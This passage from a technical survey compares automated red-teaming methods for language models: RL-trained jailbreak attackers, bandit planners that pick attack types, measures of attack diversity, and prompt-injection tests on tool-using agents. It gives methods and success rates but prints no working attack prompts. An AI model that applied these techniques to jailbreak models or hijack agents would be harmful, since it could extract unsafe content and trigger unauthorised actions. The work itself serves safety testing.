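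Attacks produced with the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues scored four times as high on both measures as those produced with a reward for success alone, but Beutel and colleagues found that they looked fairly uniform to human readers. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise long attacks, because the attacker could easily increase measured diversity by adding arbitrary text.

More variety did not mean that the attackers covered the intended goals, either. The attacker with varied goals passed the check for each goal 15% of the time, and the attackers with an added reward for difference passed only 3%. Most of their successes drew unsafe content, but not the kind that the goal specified. A developer who needs to test particular harms would have to measure separately whether attacks produce those harms.

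### Rewarding under-used strategies

More recent systems use GRPO and compare attacks within a group. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that diversity is a property of whole prompts, not individual tokens. It ranks the attacks in each group by how much each differs from the others in wording and meaning, and adds the rank to the reward. On eight targets, its attacker's diversity scores ranged from 0.956 to 0.987, higher than those of every baseline.

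The reward for difference does not account for all of this. A second version with the same reward skipped an initial stage of training on varied examples. It scored about 0.11 lower on average, which put it below AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds a library of strategies, on all eight targets. The complete attacker's attempts were varied, but very few succeeded in the tests by Kwon and colleagues.

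Variety and success do not always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained attackers were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model, but among trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more varied. The study's diversity reward was unstable, but it sometimes raised variety along with success on unfamiliar goals.

*CoFiBreak* comes closest to the remedy that Bullwinkel and colleagues propose, a reward defined in terms of strategy. Another model labels the strategies in each attack, and the attacker earns more for strategies that are less common in the rest of the group. In the simplest version, an attack with a single strategy earns −ln(p), where p is that strategy's share of the group. Suppose six of eight attacks use strategy A and two use strategy B. Each A attack earns 0.29 and each B attack earns 1.39, for an average of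 0.56. That average is the category entropy of the group, so the reward is in effect an entropy bonus on strategies instead of tokens, and rewording an A attack earns nothing extra.

A separate reward favours differences in content, measured after removing the part of the embedding that reflects the behaviour. Neither reward applies to attacks below a minimum level of effectiveness. The evaluation's list of strategies was different from the one used in training and much longer, which reduces the circularity that affected earlier work. The evaluation also compared attackers at equal numbers of successful attacks, so a higher success rate could not inflate the count of distinct strategies. Across three frontier models, CoFiBreak's attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternative, an attacker trained only for success.

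A smaller experiment removed one component at a time, using five attacks on each of 30 behaviours:

| Version | Success per attack | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| Without the content reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Without the minimum level of effectiveness | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The version with the highest diversity had the lowest success rate, because it could earn diversity rewards for attacks that did not work. Roughly doubling the standard weight on diversity also lowered success, with the share of behaviours that had at least one success in five attempts falling from 93.3% to 73.3%.

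These results support the view that the reward causes the narrowing, since changing the reward widened the range of strategies. The experiment that removed components measured embedding diversity rather than strategy counts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in strategies came from the strategy reward. The role of token entropy also remains open because *CoFiBreak* doesn't report it, and it might have risen, fallen or stayed level as the number of strategies grew.

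### The case for preventing collapse

Against well-defended targets, entropy can collapse before an attacker has found anything to learn from, so preventing collapse may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. The three-attacker comparison did not test this situation, because the same Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 23% of test behaviours with a single attempt before training. If every behaviour were equally hard, about 88% of groups of eight attacks would contain at least one success, so the attackers had plenty to learn from at the start.

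Low entropy can also limit how much an attacker varies its strategy. For a given behaviour and fixed instructions, strategy entropy cannot exceed sequence entropy if each message reveals its strategy. An attacker with 0.01 nats per token over 50 tokens has 0.5 nats of sequence entropy, too little for an even choice between two strategies. It would be hard to help such an attacker by rewarding rare strategies, because training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker sometimes writes.

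*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about red teaming, argues that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training. Its methods outperformed versions without entropy control on mathematics problems and tasks for software agents, and made it easier to train a model on one task after another. It found that numerical precision and details of the training software affected entropy, so two testers could get different entropy curves from the same method.

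Xu and colleagues' results on variety are more mixed. Balancing raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1% to 52.4%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model solved 62.4% at least once in 32 attempts with balancing and 61.3% without it, a difference of about a third of a problem. The model trained with an entropy bonus eventually had the most entropy but solved the smallest share of these problems, 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary GRPO.

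Entropy control and rewards for difference can also work together. Hong and colleagues' most varied attacker had both. A fuller test would train four versions of a current attacker, with entropy control, a strategy reward, both or neither. Each version would be trained several times, and people who did not know which version wrote which attack would label the strategies. This would show whether entropy control still makes attacks more varied once the reward favours new strategies.

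## Experiments that set the amount of exploration directly

Entropy controls affect an attacker's choice of strategy only indirectly. A planner gives researchers more direct control, because most planners have a setting for how often to try types of attack that have rarely worked or have been tried only a few times. Researchers can run the same campaign at several values of this setting and compare the results, instead of inferring the amount of exploration from an entropy curve.

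Most of these planners use bandit algorithms. In the simplest, ε-greedy, the planner picks a type at random with probability ε and otherwise uses the type with the best success rate so far.

### Choosing between a familiar type and a rare one

Suppose a planner has sent 100 queries. It used type A for 90 of them, and 54 succeeded (60%). It used type B for the other ten, and four succeeded (40%). Type A looks better, but ten tries are too few to be sure.

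The upper confidence bound (UCB) method gives each type a score, which is its success rate plus a bonus that shrinks as the planner tries it more:

score = success rate + c × √(ln n / tries)

Here n is the total number of queries and c is the exploration setting. The planner uses the type with the highest score.

| c | Score of A | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | A |
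| 1.41 | 0.92 | 1.36 | B |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 | B |

The planner switches from A to B when c reaches about 0.44. If c is 2 and B keeps succeeding 40% of the time, the planner uses B for about 35 queries in a row before returning to A.

Thompson sampling makes the choice random. For each type, the planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates, given the record so far. It draws one value from each distribution and uses the type with the higher draw. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, A's distribution now has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while B's has a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.14. B's draw is higher about 12% of the time. Some planners multiply the spread of the distributions by an adjustable factor. With half the spread, the planner would choose B less than 1% of the time.

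### More successes or more kinds of success

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from researchers at Capital One, uses Thompson sampling with an adjustable spread. Each instruction to the attacker combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, which makes about 670 million pairs. That is too many to try, so a small neural network predicts each pair's success from numerical representations of its request and tactic. A success with one pair raises the predictions for similar pairs. For each query, the planner picks 500 pairs at random, draws a score for each and uses the pair with the highest score. It never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

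The exploration setting, λ, widens the spread of the draws. The researchers compared a cautious planner (λ = 1) with an aggressive one (λ = 0.1 or 0.01) and with WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. Each run used 10,000 queries.

| Target | Planner | Successes | Different requests | Different tactics | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.168 |
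| Mistral-7B | Cautious | 3,626 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.152 |
| Mistral-7B | Aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3-70B | Cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Llama-3-70B | Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |

The last three columns describe the successful attacks only. Both planners had more successes than random combination and covered more requests. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive planner had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one, but from fewer requests. It averaged 4.3 successes per request that worked, compared with 1.2 for the cautious planner. It also succeeded with twice as many tactics, so it looks more varied by tactics but less varied by requests. Results against a third target, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the same pattern.

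In a separate test against Mistral-7B, a λ of 0.01 gave the highest success rate, about 78% by the end of the run. That setting also led to more repeated requests, so the researchers used 0.1 for Mistral-7B in the main comparison to balance success with diversity. They kept 0.01 for the two Llama models. The aggressive planner's 57% success rate against Mistral-7B isn't comparable with the 78%, because it is an average over the whole run, including the early learning period.

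Changing λ also affects how the network learns, so it is an imperfect test of exploration. But reducing only the spread of the draws, with λ kept at 1, gave a final success rate of about 0.75, so exploration probably accounts for most of the effect.

The number of tactics a planner can combine also affects how many different requests it covers. With three tactics per instruction and λ at 0.01, a planner had 5,414 successes against Mistral-7B, from 3,663 different requests. That is 40% more requests than the one-tactic planner covered with λ at 0.1, even though the lower setting favours exploitation more strongly.

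Requests can also gradually become more similar in meaning without the number of different requests falling. The aggressive planner's first 500 successes against Mistral-7B used 482 different requests, and successes 2,501 to 3,000 used 486. Over the same period, the average similarity between its requests rose from 0.147 to 0.242, while the cautious planner's rose only from 0.152 to 0.158.

### Four planners and seven types of attack

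When the list of attack types is short, a tester can track every choice. *RedTWIZ* compared four planners that chose among seven types in conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. Each planner had 200 conversations, after a probing stage of another 200 that cycled through the types in turn. The round-robin planner continued this cycle. The table shows successes out of attempts for each type, with category entropy calculated from the attempts.

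| Attack type | Round robin | ε-greedy (ε = 0.3) | UCB (c = 2) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | 16 of 29 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | Not used |
| Security questions | 23 of 29 | 8 of 9 | 30 of 35 | 15 of 22 |
| Code completion | 24 of 28 | 126 of 147 | 51 of 57 | 105 of 121 |
| Code translation | 27 of 29 | 9 of 11 | 23 of 28 | 2 of 2 |
| RedTreez | 25 of 28 | 8 of 10 | 11 of 13 | Not used |
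| Red-DAT | 24 of 29 | 4 of 7 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 27 |
| MRT-Ferret | 25 of 28 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 27 | 24 of 28 |
| Total | 164 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 168 of 200 | 168 of 200 |
| Category entropy (nats) | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| Effective number of types | 7.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

The paper reports 156 successes (78%) for round robin, but its counts for the seven types add up to 164 (82%). With only 200 conversations per planner, chance could explain the gap between round robin and the other planners, whichever total is correct.

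The planner's record gives the exact category entropy of these 200 choices without anyone having to label the attacks afterwards or see the attacker's token probabilities. Unlike token entropy, category entropy leaves out variation in wording. The three adaptive planners had almost the same success rate, but UCB used the equivalent of 5.9 attack types and ε-greedy only 2.9. The researchers chose UCB for their tournaments partly because it kept using a broader range of types.

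As with an entropy bonus, however, the developers' settings can determine where this entropy levels off. Once an ε-greedy planner with seven types and an ε of 0.3 settles on one type, its entropy stays at about 1.03 nats whatever the target does, very close to the 1.05 in the table. Low entropy also doesn't show that the neglected types were ineffective. The Thompson planner never used RedTreez in these 200 conversations, although RedTreez worked in 25 of 28 attempts under round robin.

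Category entropy also covers only the attack types that the researchers listed in advance, and it doesn't measure any loss of variety within a type. Its value depends on how they divide the list. For example, code completion and code translation use the same framework, so a tester could reasonably count them as one type. Merging them would lower the entropy from 1.77 to 1.50 nats for UCB, but only from 1.14 to 1.09 nats for Thompson sampling.

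Choosing types adaptively helped much more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against Llama. Round robin succeeded in 29% of conversations, ε-greedy in 57%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%. A planner can't be expected to do better than its best type, so at least one type probably worked about 70% of the time, far above the average. Against Llama, most types worked about equally well, so a planner had little to gain by choosing between them.

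The researchers also tested planners that chose among ten kinds of harmful goal, separately for each type of attack. UCB chose among them almost evenly, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, practically the maximum for ten options. With too few conversations for so many options, its bonus for rarely tried goals outweighed the differences in success. The entropy was high because the planner had learned little. The researchers used ε-greedy for this choice instead.

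### How many queries adaptation needs

*Red-Bandit* gives more evidence about budgets. Its planner has ten specialised attackers to choose from, one per writing style. The researchers compared it with Atoxia, an attacker that does not adapt to the target during testing, on 104 harmful instructions. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

| Method | One attempt per instruction | Up to ten attempts |
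|---|---|---|
| Atoxia | 48.2% | 82.4% |
| ε-greedy planner (ε = 0.1) | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| UCB planner (c = √2) | 29.8% | 93.3% |

Atoxia did better with one attempt per instruction and worse with ten, and the same reversal occurred with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that adaptation helps only when there are enough queries to identify the best style. One attempt per instruction gives the planner 104 queries, or about ten for each style. If one style works 50% of the time and another 40%, the weaker style will do at least as well about 41% of the time when each is tried ten times.

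However, the planner may have benefited from variety itself. One success in ten attempts is enough, so trying several styles helps even if the planner never learns which is best. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 29.8% per attempt would give a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, which is higher than the UCB planner's success rate. Comparing the UCB planner with one that chose styles at random, also with ten attempts, would show how much the learning contributed.

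One test against Llama-3.1-8B, with one attempt per instruction, did include random choice. Adding the planner raised success from 38.5% to 50.9% when the writers had no reinforcement learning, and from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of three instructions, when they did. Despite these very different gains, category entropy as a share of its maximum fell by almost the same amount, from 0.98 to 0.65 in the first comparison and from 0.98 to 0.67 in the second.

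The planner's choices are also an uncertain guide to a target's weaknesses. Across four targets, the ε-greedy and UCB planners used the same style most often on only one. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects for 71% of its attacks, while UCB used them for 10% and most often chose historical scenarios. A tester should try each style equally often before concluding that a planner's most-used style is the target's main weakness.

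### Exploring first and exploiting later

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) separates exploration and exploitation into two training stages instead of balancing them at every query. The exploration stage rewards the attacker for prompts that differ in wording and meaning from others in the batch, regardless of how the target answers. A separate model then paraphrases the best candidates, and the exploitation stage starts from the most novel versions. The reward in this second stage combines novelty with the toxicity of the target's most toxic answer out of several. A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its exploration-stage version at first and then weakens. Lee and Lee choose the final version by the harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity, which is low if either one is low.

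Against a small Llama model, the finished attacker had a Self-BLEU of 0.03 and an average toxicity score of 0.65. CALM, the best of four alternatives, scored 0.23 and 0.61. Some of the attacker's variety may come from its starting prompts, because it continues prompts from a large human-written collection.

Removing individual components lowered both diversity and toxicity. Keeping the KL penalty constant did so, for example, which supports relaxing it gradually. But none of the tests trained an attacker on both goals at once for the same total time, so they don't show that separating the stages caused the improvement. Both stages include a small bonus for token entropy. Lee and Lee say the bonus is meant to stabilize training and does not materially affect their diversity measures.

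### Making old weaknesses stop paying

Yun and colleagues instead change the target model, training it at regular intervals to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. After each update, they reset the attacker to its starting weights. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find others. The interval between updates controls how much the attacker explores.

In the earlier example with three strategies, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the penalty weight is 0.2, so the attacker uses the first strategy 77% of the time. If the target learns to block that strategy completely, a restarted attacker uses the second one 63% of the time. If the target then blocks the second as well, the next attacker uses the third 45% of the time. Each attacker clearly favours one strategy, but together they cover all three.

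In the published examples, attackers from earlier methods each stayed within one of 11 categories of harm, while the new method reached six. Updating the target added only 6% to the training time. Yun and colleagues also report a gain of more than 400 times over a GFlowNet attacker, based on the cross-tests described earlier for one small Qwen target. After training on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, the target still failed on 31.28% of the new method's prompts. With the roles swapped, it failed on 0.07%. The ratio is very imprecise because the lower rate is equivalent to about two prompts in 3,072. The higher rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over three runs.

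Diversity rose with each round of updates and levelled off after about five, which the researchers take as a sign that five rounds are enough. But the method reached only six of 11 categories, so the plateau could also mean that it had stopped finding weaknesses that were still there. The method also requires permission to retrain the target, which outside testers rarely have.

### Rewards for apparent progress

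Extra rewards can also narrow a search. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that archives the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They tested GPT-4o-mini as an agent with access to files, email and the web. They counted each alert from an automatic detector as a finding, but counted an attack as verified only when they could trace a harmful action to a malicious instruction.

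In one comparison, the researchers added large rewards for signs of a successful attack, a technique known as reward shaping. Findings fell from 16 to 1, and the agent's tool calls fell from 84 to 7. The researchers attribute this to the search settling too early on a few situations. Neither run produced a verified attack, so the comparison shows that activity fell but not that real discoveries were lost.

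Chance could explain much of the fall in findings. The comparison used a single random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In another experiment, the same method without extra rewards gave 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings across five seeds, so one finding is an ordinary result. The 16 came from the seed used in the comparison. The fall in tool calls is better evidence of reduced exploration, but it also comes from one pair of runs. With a simpler way of recording situations, the rewards instead raised tool calls from 4 to 136 and findings from 2 to 18, again without a verified attack.

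Verified attacks were rare throughout. Bhatt and colleagues report 13 in total, although the 28 runs in their results table add up to 17. Either number is too small to establish which search method is best. In a separate experiment without a filter for suspicious prompts, they ran up to 100 agents with different seeds. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents, but the number of attacks kept rising, reaching 54 with 100 agents.

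## How the measures of diversity compare

A search like that of Bhatt and colleagues can keep finding new attacks after it has stopped finding new types of attack. How diverse any set of attacks looks likewise depends on whether a tester compares their wording, meaning, topics, strategies or effects on the target, so an attacker can look varied by one measure and repetitive by another.

### Repeated word sequences

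The simplest measures compare wording. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a score that researchers developed to evaluate machine translation. For each text, a program finds the share of its single words that also occur in the other texts, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty b for short texts. Self-BLEU is the average over all N texts:

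Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" share 5/6 of their single words, 4/5 of their two-word sequences, 3/4 of their three-word sequences and 2/3 of their four-word sequences, so the pair has a Self-BLEU of 0.76. If the second sentence were "a kitten was lying across that carpet", the score would be zero, although the meaning would be almost the same. The opposite error occurs when an attacker puts many different requests into one long template, because the shared text keeps Self-BLEU high. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of texts, since each one has more chances of matching another.

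Distinct-k and entropy-k use the pooled text of all the attacks:

Distinct-k = number of different k-word sequences / total number of k-word sequences

Entropy-k = −Σ q(g) ln q(g)

Here q(g) is the share of all k-word sequences that are sequence g. When k is 1, entropy-k is the pooled-word entropy described earlier. In the same example, an attacker keeps sending one text of 64 different words. A thousand copies give a distinct-2 of 63/63,000, or 0.001, which is low enough to show the repetition. Entropy-2 is ln 63, or 4.14 nats, the same as for a single copy. A tester would notice the repetition only by comparing it with the 11.05 nats that a thousand texts with no word pairs in common would give.

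Distinct-k has a different flaw. It falls as the sample grows, even if the attacker stays the same. For example, if an attacker is equally likely to choose any of eight texts that have the same length and share no word sequences, distinct-k averages 0.66 in a sample of eight attacks and 0.10 in a sample of 80.

### Average distance in meaning

Embedding distance is meant to recognise paraphrases. The usual summary averages it over all pairs:

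Mean embedding distance = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(φᵢ, φⱼ))

The sum runs over pairs of texts, φᵢ is the embedding of text i, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This average is a poor measure of how many different attacks there are. The mean distance is 0.40 whether an attacker sends 50 copies each of two attacks that are 0.8 apart or 100 different attacks that are all 0.4 apart.

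Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, an early attempt to make trained attackers more varied, added a measure that separates these cases. The Vendi score starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of texts, divides it by N, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues λ:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of different texts, which ranges from 1 if all N texts are identical to N if they have nothing in common. It is 2.0 for the two repeated attacks and 12.1 for the 100 different ones.

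The choice of measure can affect how much more diverse one attacker appears than another. Zhao and colleagues compared their attacker with that of Hong and colleagues at settings where both succeeded about 87% of the time. The Zhao attacker's mean embedding distance was only 5% higher (0.378 against 0.360), but its Vendi score for meaning was 45% higher.

If training rewards average distance from earlier prompts, an attacker can also exploit it by repeating an unusual prompt. For example, if the record holds 1,000 prompts and one is at a distance of 1 from all the others, a copy of that prompt has an average distance of 0.999 from the record and earns almost the full reward. Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of repetition in attackers trained with the reward of Hong and colleagues. They instead compared each new prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours in the record, so the reward disappears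 after 16 copies. When they compared prompts with the whole record again, mean embedding distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while both Vendi scores and the diversity of wording fell. The differences are small given only three runs per setting, but they fit the usual pattern in which a rewarded measure improves at the expense of others.

### Topic diversity

Two attacks can differ in wording and in general meaning but still seek the same kind of harmful content. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, therefore take embeddings from a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise types of harm. For a prompt p and the target's response r, topic diversity is

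D_topic = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos(ψ(p, r), ψ(p′, r′))

where ψ is the classifier's embedding and the sum runs over the k most similar prompt–response pairs. The value rises with k, so two results are comparable only if k is the same.

Ding and colleagues checked the measure by building sets from existing attack prompts in which they knew what varied. They measured variety in wording as one minus the average BLEU overlap, and variety in general meaning with an ordinary embedding model.

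| Set of prompts | Wording | General meaning | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics (three sets) | 0.01–0.04 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic (three sets) | 0.03–0.09 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The ordinary embedding model generally gave higher diversity scores to sets of prompts on one topic than to sets on many, because it responded more to the templates than to the topics. The topic measure clearly separated single-topic sets from many-topic sets with one of the three safety classifiers tested, but the scores overlapped with the other two. A tester who uses this measure with a different classifier should check that it still separates the two groups.

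Ding and colleagues then compared attackers by the diversity of their successful attacks. These are the results against GPT-4o. ASTRAL works from a preset list of topics and templates, and the others choose their own topics.

| Attacker | Success rate | Wording | General meaning | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRAL | 6.6% | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.137 |
| Reward for success only | 37.7% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.021 |
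| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 82.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.139 |

CALM and RedTopic had almost the same diversity of wording, but RedTopic's topic diversity was 13 times as high. CALM's successful attacks repeatedly used stories about assassins. Across seven targets, diversity of wording and diversity of general meaning showed no clear link to attack success, whereas topic diversity fell as success rose.

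The lack of correlation between diversity of wording and success holds mainly among the trained attackers. Collections of fixed templates have almost no diversity of wording and seldom succeed against GPT-4o, so including them creates a positive correlation. Comparing different methods also can't show that seeking success causes topics to narrow. Adding the topic measure to DiveR-CT's reward was a better test. Its topic diversity rose from 0.017 to 0.048, and its success rate fell from 80% to 48%.

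RedTopic's high score is partly circular, because its training rewarded topic diversity as measured by the same classifier. But when the researchers instead sorted successful attacks into 12 standard categories of harm, RedTopic's category entropy was still 21% higher than that of other attackers without preset topics.

The study's main measure combines success and diversity by adding up the topic diversity of the successful attacks and dividing by the number of attempts. Very different attackers can therefore get similar scores. One version of RedTopic succeeded 6.7% of the time with a topic diversity of 0.283, for a combined score of 1.89%. Another succeeded 61.8% of the time with a topic diversity of 0.028, for a score of 1.72%.

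### Counting clusters of successful attacks

A count of clusters is easier to interpret than an average distance. Kwon and colleagues counted distinct attacks by greedy clustering, which typically takes successful attacks one at a time, adds each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new cluster. They set the similarity threshold at 0.7. They also calculated other measures for the same attackers, averaged over three trials of 1,024 attacks. The first attacker in the table had no attack training and worked from examples in its instructions.

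| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Stable-GFlowNet found the most clusters by far, but the attacker with only examples looks much more varied by every other diversity measure. Both results can be correct because an average describes how different two typical attacks are, while a cluster count is a total over all the attacker's successes. An attacker with 26 very different successes can have a high average but few clusters, while one with 950 successes can repeat itself often and still find more clusters.

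Unequal sample sizes may also exaggerate the gap, because distinct-k falls as the sample grows even when the attacker stays the same. The attacker with only examples had a vocabulary of about 350 words, which suggests that the text measures cover only successful prompts. If so, its distinct-3 was computed from about 26 prompts and Stable-GFlowNet's from about 950.

Cluster counts depend heavily on the clustering method. In a separate comparison, Kwon and colleagues grouped the same successes in three ways:

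| Attacker | Successes | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Greedy clustering finds five times as many clusters for Jailbreak-R1 as for the GFlowNet attacker, but HDBSCAN finds fewer than half as many. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as noise, so it discards most of the successes of an attacker that never repeats itself. It is therefore poorly suited to counting unusual weaknesses. Stable-GFlowNet ranks first by all three methods, which is stronger evidence of diversity than any single count.

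A method's reported success rate should also agree with its number of successes. Kwon and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming, a method that fills a grid of preset styles and topics, succeeded 66% of the time. But their clustering comparison gives it 38 successes, which would be under 4% of 1,024 attacks. The published figures don't explain the difference.

### Shares of labelled categories

If a tester can label each successful attack with one of K classes, the shares pₖ of the classes give three related measures:

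Category entropy: H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Normalized entropy: H / ln K

Gini–Simpson index: 1 − Σ pₖ²

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two attacks drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different classes. Suppose 100 successful attacks fall into four classes of 70, 10, 10 and 10. Category entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, which is 0.94 nats. Dividing by ln 4 gives a normalized entropy of 0.68. The Gini–Simpson index is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03) = 0.48.

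Entropy is more sensitive to rare classes than the index is. Suppose 100 attacks split 70 and 30 between two classes, with two other classes unused. Entropy is then 0.61 nats and the index is 0.42. Moving one attack from the second class into each unused class raises entropy by 14% but the index by only 3%. A tester who cares about rare weaknesses will prefer entropy, while one who worries about a single class dominating may prefer the index, which is also less affected by a few wrong labels.

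Normalized entropy depends on whether K includes classes that the attacker never used. If the 70, 10, 10 and 10 split came from a list of eight possible classes, normalized entropy would be 0.45 instead of 0.68.

The small-sample bias described earlier lowers category entropy by an average of about (K − 1)/2N nats for N attacks:

| Number of classes | Average error with 20 attacks | Average error with 100 attacks |
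|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.075 | −0.015 |
| 11 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

If the shares in the example were the attacker's true ones, samples of 20 successes would give an average entropy of about 0.86 nats, and samples of 100 would give about 0.93. With 11 classes, an attacker could appear to gain 0.2 nats of variety just because it succeeded 100 times instead of 20. The Gini–Simpson index has a simple correction, multiplication by N/(N − 1), which changes 0.480 to 0.485 in the example.

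In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that labels are necessary because prompts can vary in their embeddings without varying in attack style or type of harm. They use a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 types of harm and 11 attack styles, and keep the prompt with the highest harm score in each cell. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the harm scores in the grid.

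Their comparison with a GFlowNet attacker supports the argument. That attacker learned partly from stored prompts, and the store rejected any new prompt too close in wording or embedding to one already there. It covered 74% to 80% of the grid, depending on the target, while the attackers that Wang and colleagues trained with rewards for particular cells covered 96% to 98%. This comparison is also partly circular, since only their method trained on the grid they used for evaluation.

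The labels came from a language model, so the researchers had a different model relabel the styles. QD-Scores fell by 2% to 14%, but the methods' ranking didn't change. A different list of styles could have a larger effect, but the researchers did not test one.

Coverage also doesn't measure how often the attacker produces each kind of prompt. A single prompt fills a cell, so coverage can be complete even if 99% of attacks use one style. A cell counts as covered even when its best prompt has a low harm score, so coverage measures what the attacker tried more than what worked.

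### Counting what an agent does

Text is a less reliable guide to attack diversity when the target is an agent that can use tools. The same injected instruction might lead an agent to send an email in one setting and change a stored record in another, while ten different instructions might all lead to the same email. Measures for agents therefore count actions and their consequences.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) classifies each successful prompt injection by its consequence, the method of persuasion, and the environment where the agent read the injected text, such as a calendar or a mailbox. It counts each combination of the three with at least one success as a vulnerability. An injection is successful only if the intended consequence occurred and the record of the agent's actions connects that consequence to the injected text.

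The researchers ran their system with four attacker models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and calculated normalized entropy for methods and consequences:

| Attacker model | Success, AgentDojo | Success, AgentDyn | Method entropy | Consequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 52.4% | 37.8% | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.9% | 24.8% | 0.765 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.9% | 32.1% | 0.794 | 0.770 |
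| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 42.3% | 0.768 | 0.593 |

On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had nearly equal success rates and method entropy, so a tester who labelled only methods would have missed a large difference between them. Gemini's consequence entropy was much lower because its successes fell mostly into a few types of consequence.

These values depend on how the researchers grouped the consequences. The researchers count 43 distinct consequences for Gemini-3.7-Flash. With 43 classes, a normalized entropy of 0.903 would imply a Gini–Simpson index above 0.9, but the reported index is 0.736. The two values would fit about five classes, so the researchers probably grouped consequences into broad types for this calculation. The calculation also counts each vulnerability once, so it doesn't show how often the attacker repeated itself.

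He and colleagues also tested exploration and exploitation separately. One component of their system looks for new vulnerabilities, and another confirms and extends those already found.

| Version | Success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploitation only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploitation alone had a slightly higher success rate than exploration alone, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Each component proposes up to eight tests per round, so the version with both may have run twice as many tests. That could explain part of its lead, but not the difference between exploitation alone and exploration alone.

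A count is more informative when the tester knows the maximum. The system found successful attacks through all 27 environments but triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something. The remaining 38 may be safe, or the attacker may have failed to reach them. Entropy calculated only from successful attacks does not reveal these untriggered tools.

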